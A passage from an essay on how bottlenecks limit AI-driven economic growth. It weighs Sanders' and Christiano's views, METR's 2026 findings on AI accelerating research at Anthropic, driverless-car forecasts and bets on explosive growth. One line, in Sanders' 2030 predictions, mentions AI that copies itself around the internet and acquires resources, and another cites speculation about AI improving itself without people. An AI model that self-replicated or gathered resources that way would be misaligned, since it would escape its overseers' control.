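Sanders did expect AI to speed up progress, but by roughly as much as better software tools already do, because AI that does some tasks well and others badly is held back by the ones it does badly. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time. If AI automated half their work, he said, they could do the work of 800, which would be great but not "path-breaking". The company would also buy far more of whatever had become cheap, but each extra unit would help less than the last. Even with free labour, its researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

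He doubted that even human-level AGI at human cost would change much at first. Companies could hire millions more clever people to do AI research but choose not to, so the limit must be how much they are willing to spend. He admitted this was a massive oversimplification, because an AGI can be improved and copied. A company that wants 10,000 more experts has to wait for people to train, but it could copy an expert AI as soon as it had the hardware.

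The step from 400 to 800 follows a general formula. Suppose a share *s* of the work becomes instant, while the rest is still necessary and takes as long as before. A project that took one year now takes 1 − *s* years, so output per year is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

Going from 90% to 99% automation covers only another 9% of the original work, but it multiplies output by ten again. So anyone who expects AI to make the economy a hundred times larger has good reason to ask whether it can do nearly all tasks.

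The same table also supports Christiano. AI that did 90% of human work would fail Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' test, but the resulting tenfold rise in world output would be a transformation by almost any standard. Everyone might still have a job, with the whole workforce doing the remaining tenth. Spread over 20 years, the rise would mean growth of about 12% a year. If AI did 50% of the work, output would double, which over ten years means growth of about 7% a year. These bottlenecks limit the size of the transformation, but they do not delay it until AI meets the bar.

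The formula can be too pessimistic, because firms can often do less of the slow work. A drug company with unlimited free computer modelling could choose better candidates and run fewer failed trials, even if AI didn't make any single trial faster. The formula can also be too optimistic, because AI's work takes some time, somebody may have to check it, and the people it frees may be no use elsewhere, as with programmers who can't make a wind tunnel run faster.

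For AI research, Sanders suggested a less rigid model, in which labour and capital (mostly chips) contribute equally. In the usual version of such a model, output grows with the square root of labour if the number of chips stays the same, so ten times the research takes a hundred times the labour. Output has no fixed ceiling, but adding labour soon becomes a very inefficient way to increase it.

### Whether money would remove the bottlenecks

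One reader asked why Sanders looked only at OpenAI. The reader argued that AI that cheaply did half of all work would be so valuable that investors would put large sums into AI companies, which could then buy more chips. The reader also thought that an AGI that cost as much as a human worker would be a much better bargain, since it could work around the clock, move between fields and pass on what it learned. Sanders "absolutely" agreed that AI would probably create immense economic value before it met the bar. He maintained only that a fourfold increase in labour would not produce transformative AGI overnight.

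Revenue has since grown much as the reader expected. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covered. Customers will clearly pay for uneven AI. But chip factories and power stations still take years to build, however much money is available.

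Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already allowed for some of this in their forecast, because they assumed that early AGI would speed up both progress and investment. But Sanders argued that if training the first AGI takes a vast number of chips, only its weaker predecessors can help to build them.

Another critic thought the forecast still treated good and bad surprises unequally. Its last five conditions allow for war, depression and other events that could throw progress off course, but there are no matching entries for events that could put it back on course. The critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an AGI too expensive for ordinary work, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the chance that at least one does so is

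1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Giving each of the three events a 5% probability would raise the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, which is within the contest judges' range. At 1% each, the forecast would be about 3%. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that doing so was "very reasonable". The 5% figures are only illustrative, and the critic conceded that they may be too high if most worlds that miss the 2043 deadline miss it by decades. But in two of the three events, AI below the bar helps bring about AI that meets it, as Christiano expected.

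### Robot bodies

Christiano thought a powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a person's. Sanders replied by citing the rarity of remotely operated robots. Christiano then explained that by "powerful" he had meant more capable than a human, and that he assumed human-level AGI would need cheap, human-like bodies.

Sanders' evidence comes from human operators, so it shows only what a human-level mind can do with today's robots. It does not test Christiano's claim about more powerful AI. A much better controller might do more with the same robots, or it might also fail because of their weak grip and poor sensors.

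Christiano considered the subject mostly a digression, and robots do matter less for growth than for the bar. Suppose half of all work happens at a computer. If AI made that half instant, output could double under the formula without new robots, provided the people who used to do that work could help with the rest.

### Evidence from AI research

Research on AI itself is the best place to look for the effect Christiano predicted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a team from METR, conducted between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was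 confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

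Tom Davidson (2026), who studies the economics of automated research at the research group Forethought, concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He argued that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out strong bottleneck views, which hold that research would already have run short of computing power for experiments. He thought a later shortage, which he had always found more plausible, was still possible.

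Sanders' view passes this test. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. In his model, with labour and chips contributing equally, that takes slightly more than three times the labour, less than the fourfold boost he was prepared to imagine. A tenfold increase in pace without a matching increase in chips would be much harder for him to explain. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that AI might, in less than a year, be able to improve itself without people, though he called the extrapolation naive.

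Anthropic's figures on code offer a test of the strict version of the bottleneck formula. In the second quarter of 2026, its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If contributors had spent half their time on code, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, because the other work would have taken up all their time. An eightfold rise means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is of little use.

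Both are probably true. If coding and other work contribute equally in the more flexible model, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. But programmers tend to write longer code with AI. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use it. Programmers also make minor changes they would not have bothered with before. Counting lines therefore exaggerates the gain, perhaps by a lot.

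METR's tests of AI models show the unevenness that Sanders described. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave AI models a large set of tasks that people had also done, and rated each task's difficulty by how long people took. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the 2026 update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

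The same models did badly at some work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test is a central part of research, so weak judgement could become the kind of bottleneck Sanders had in mind. It could also be temporary, as many earlier weaknesses were.

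Even very fast AI research might not change the wider economy for some time. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI disagreed about when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was 2035 to 2040. Erdil's was 2055 to 2060, because he thought common sense, long independent projects and routine physical work would prove harder for AI than mathematics or coding. Erdil and Davidson could both be right, because AI research happens mostly on computers and employs few people, so it could speed up several times over while nursing, building and farming hardly changed.

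### Driverless cars and the predictions for 2030

Sanders often used driverless cars as evidence that real-world skills take AI a long time to learn. Christiano objected that he was counting the same difficulty several times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already thought that existing algorithms were inadequate and that cars carried far too little computing power. Either problem would explain the delays in driverless cars, so those delays were poor evidence for a third problem, slow learning.

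Christiano's record on forecasting driverless cars was mixed. In 2017 his median forecast was that people could hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but the true number was zero or one. In 2023 he gave perhaps an 80% chance that within ten years a driverless car would drive in a random American city as well as a tourist. He wrote in *Self-driving car bets* that the slow progress had lowered his expectations for AI, but he still gave at least a 30% chance of "truly crazy stuff" within a decade.

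Sanders had made a better prediction in 2018, that driverless cars would arrive as taxis years before anyone could buy one and would spread slowly from city to city. By 2023 he was regularly riding in them in San Francisco. He said that he would not change his forecast for transformative AGI if driverless cars were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere. He would raise it a great deal if the cars could quickly learn the signs and rules of any new country.

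He also expected people to keep driving some taxis for many years after that. A driverless taxi costs a lot to own but little to run, so it suits steady demand all day, while human drivers could cover the evening rush. AI would then have changed the taxi business a great deal, even though it fell short of doing nearly all the work.

In 2023 Sanders listed things that he predicted would not exist by 2030:

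- AI drivers that work in any country, or an AI that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it
- AI swimming instructors, shop workers and home cleaners
- AI managers, and AI chief executives running their own companies
- AI that can do all of the job he had at OpenAI in 2023
- AI that copies itself around the internet and acquires resources

Most of these would be better evidence about the bar than about Christiano's view of growth. AI could automate most research even if there were no AI swimming instructors. Sanders' own job is the best test of their disagreement, because Christiano expected AI to take over that kind of work early. Even there, "all" is a strict condition, and the prediction would still hold if an AI did nine-tenths of the job.

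### Bets on growth

Sanders also made a bet about growth with Barnett. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduced the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by January 1, 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in a single year. Sanders then pays him what $4,000 invested in an American stock index fund in July 2023 would be worth at that time. Otherwise, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 invested in the same way.

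At those odds, the bet favours Sanders if the chance of such growth is below 20%, so we can't tell from his willingness to bet whether he thinks the chance is 15% or 0.1%. The test is also demanding, because output growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months. If AI doubled the world economy over a decade, Sanders would probably win the bet, even though Christiano would call that world transformed.

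Caplan made a similar bet with Barnett on output alone, for $2,000 against $500. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, politics being the worst, and asked how output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. But Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win. One of Caplan's readers also pointed out that countries that kept such obstacles might lose out to countries that removed them.

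Three years later, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not, so the break-even chance is again 20%. The required growth is half that in Barnett's bet and concerns only one country, but it has to happen within about seven years rather than almost twenty.
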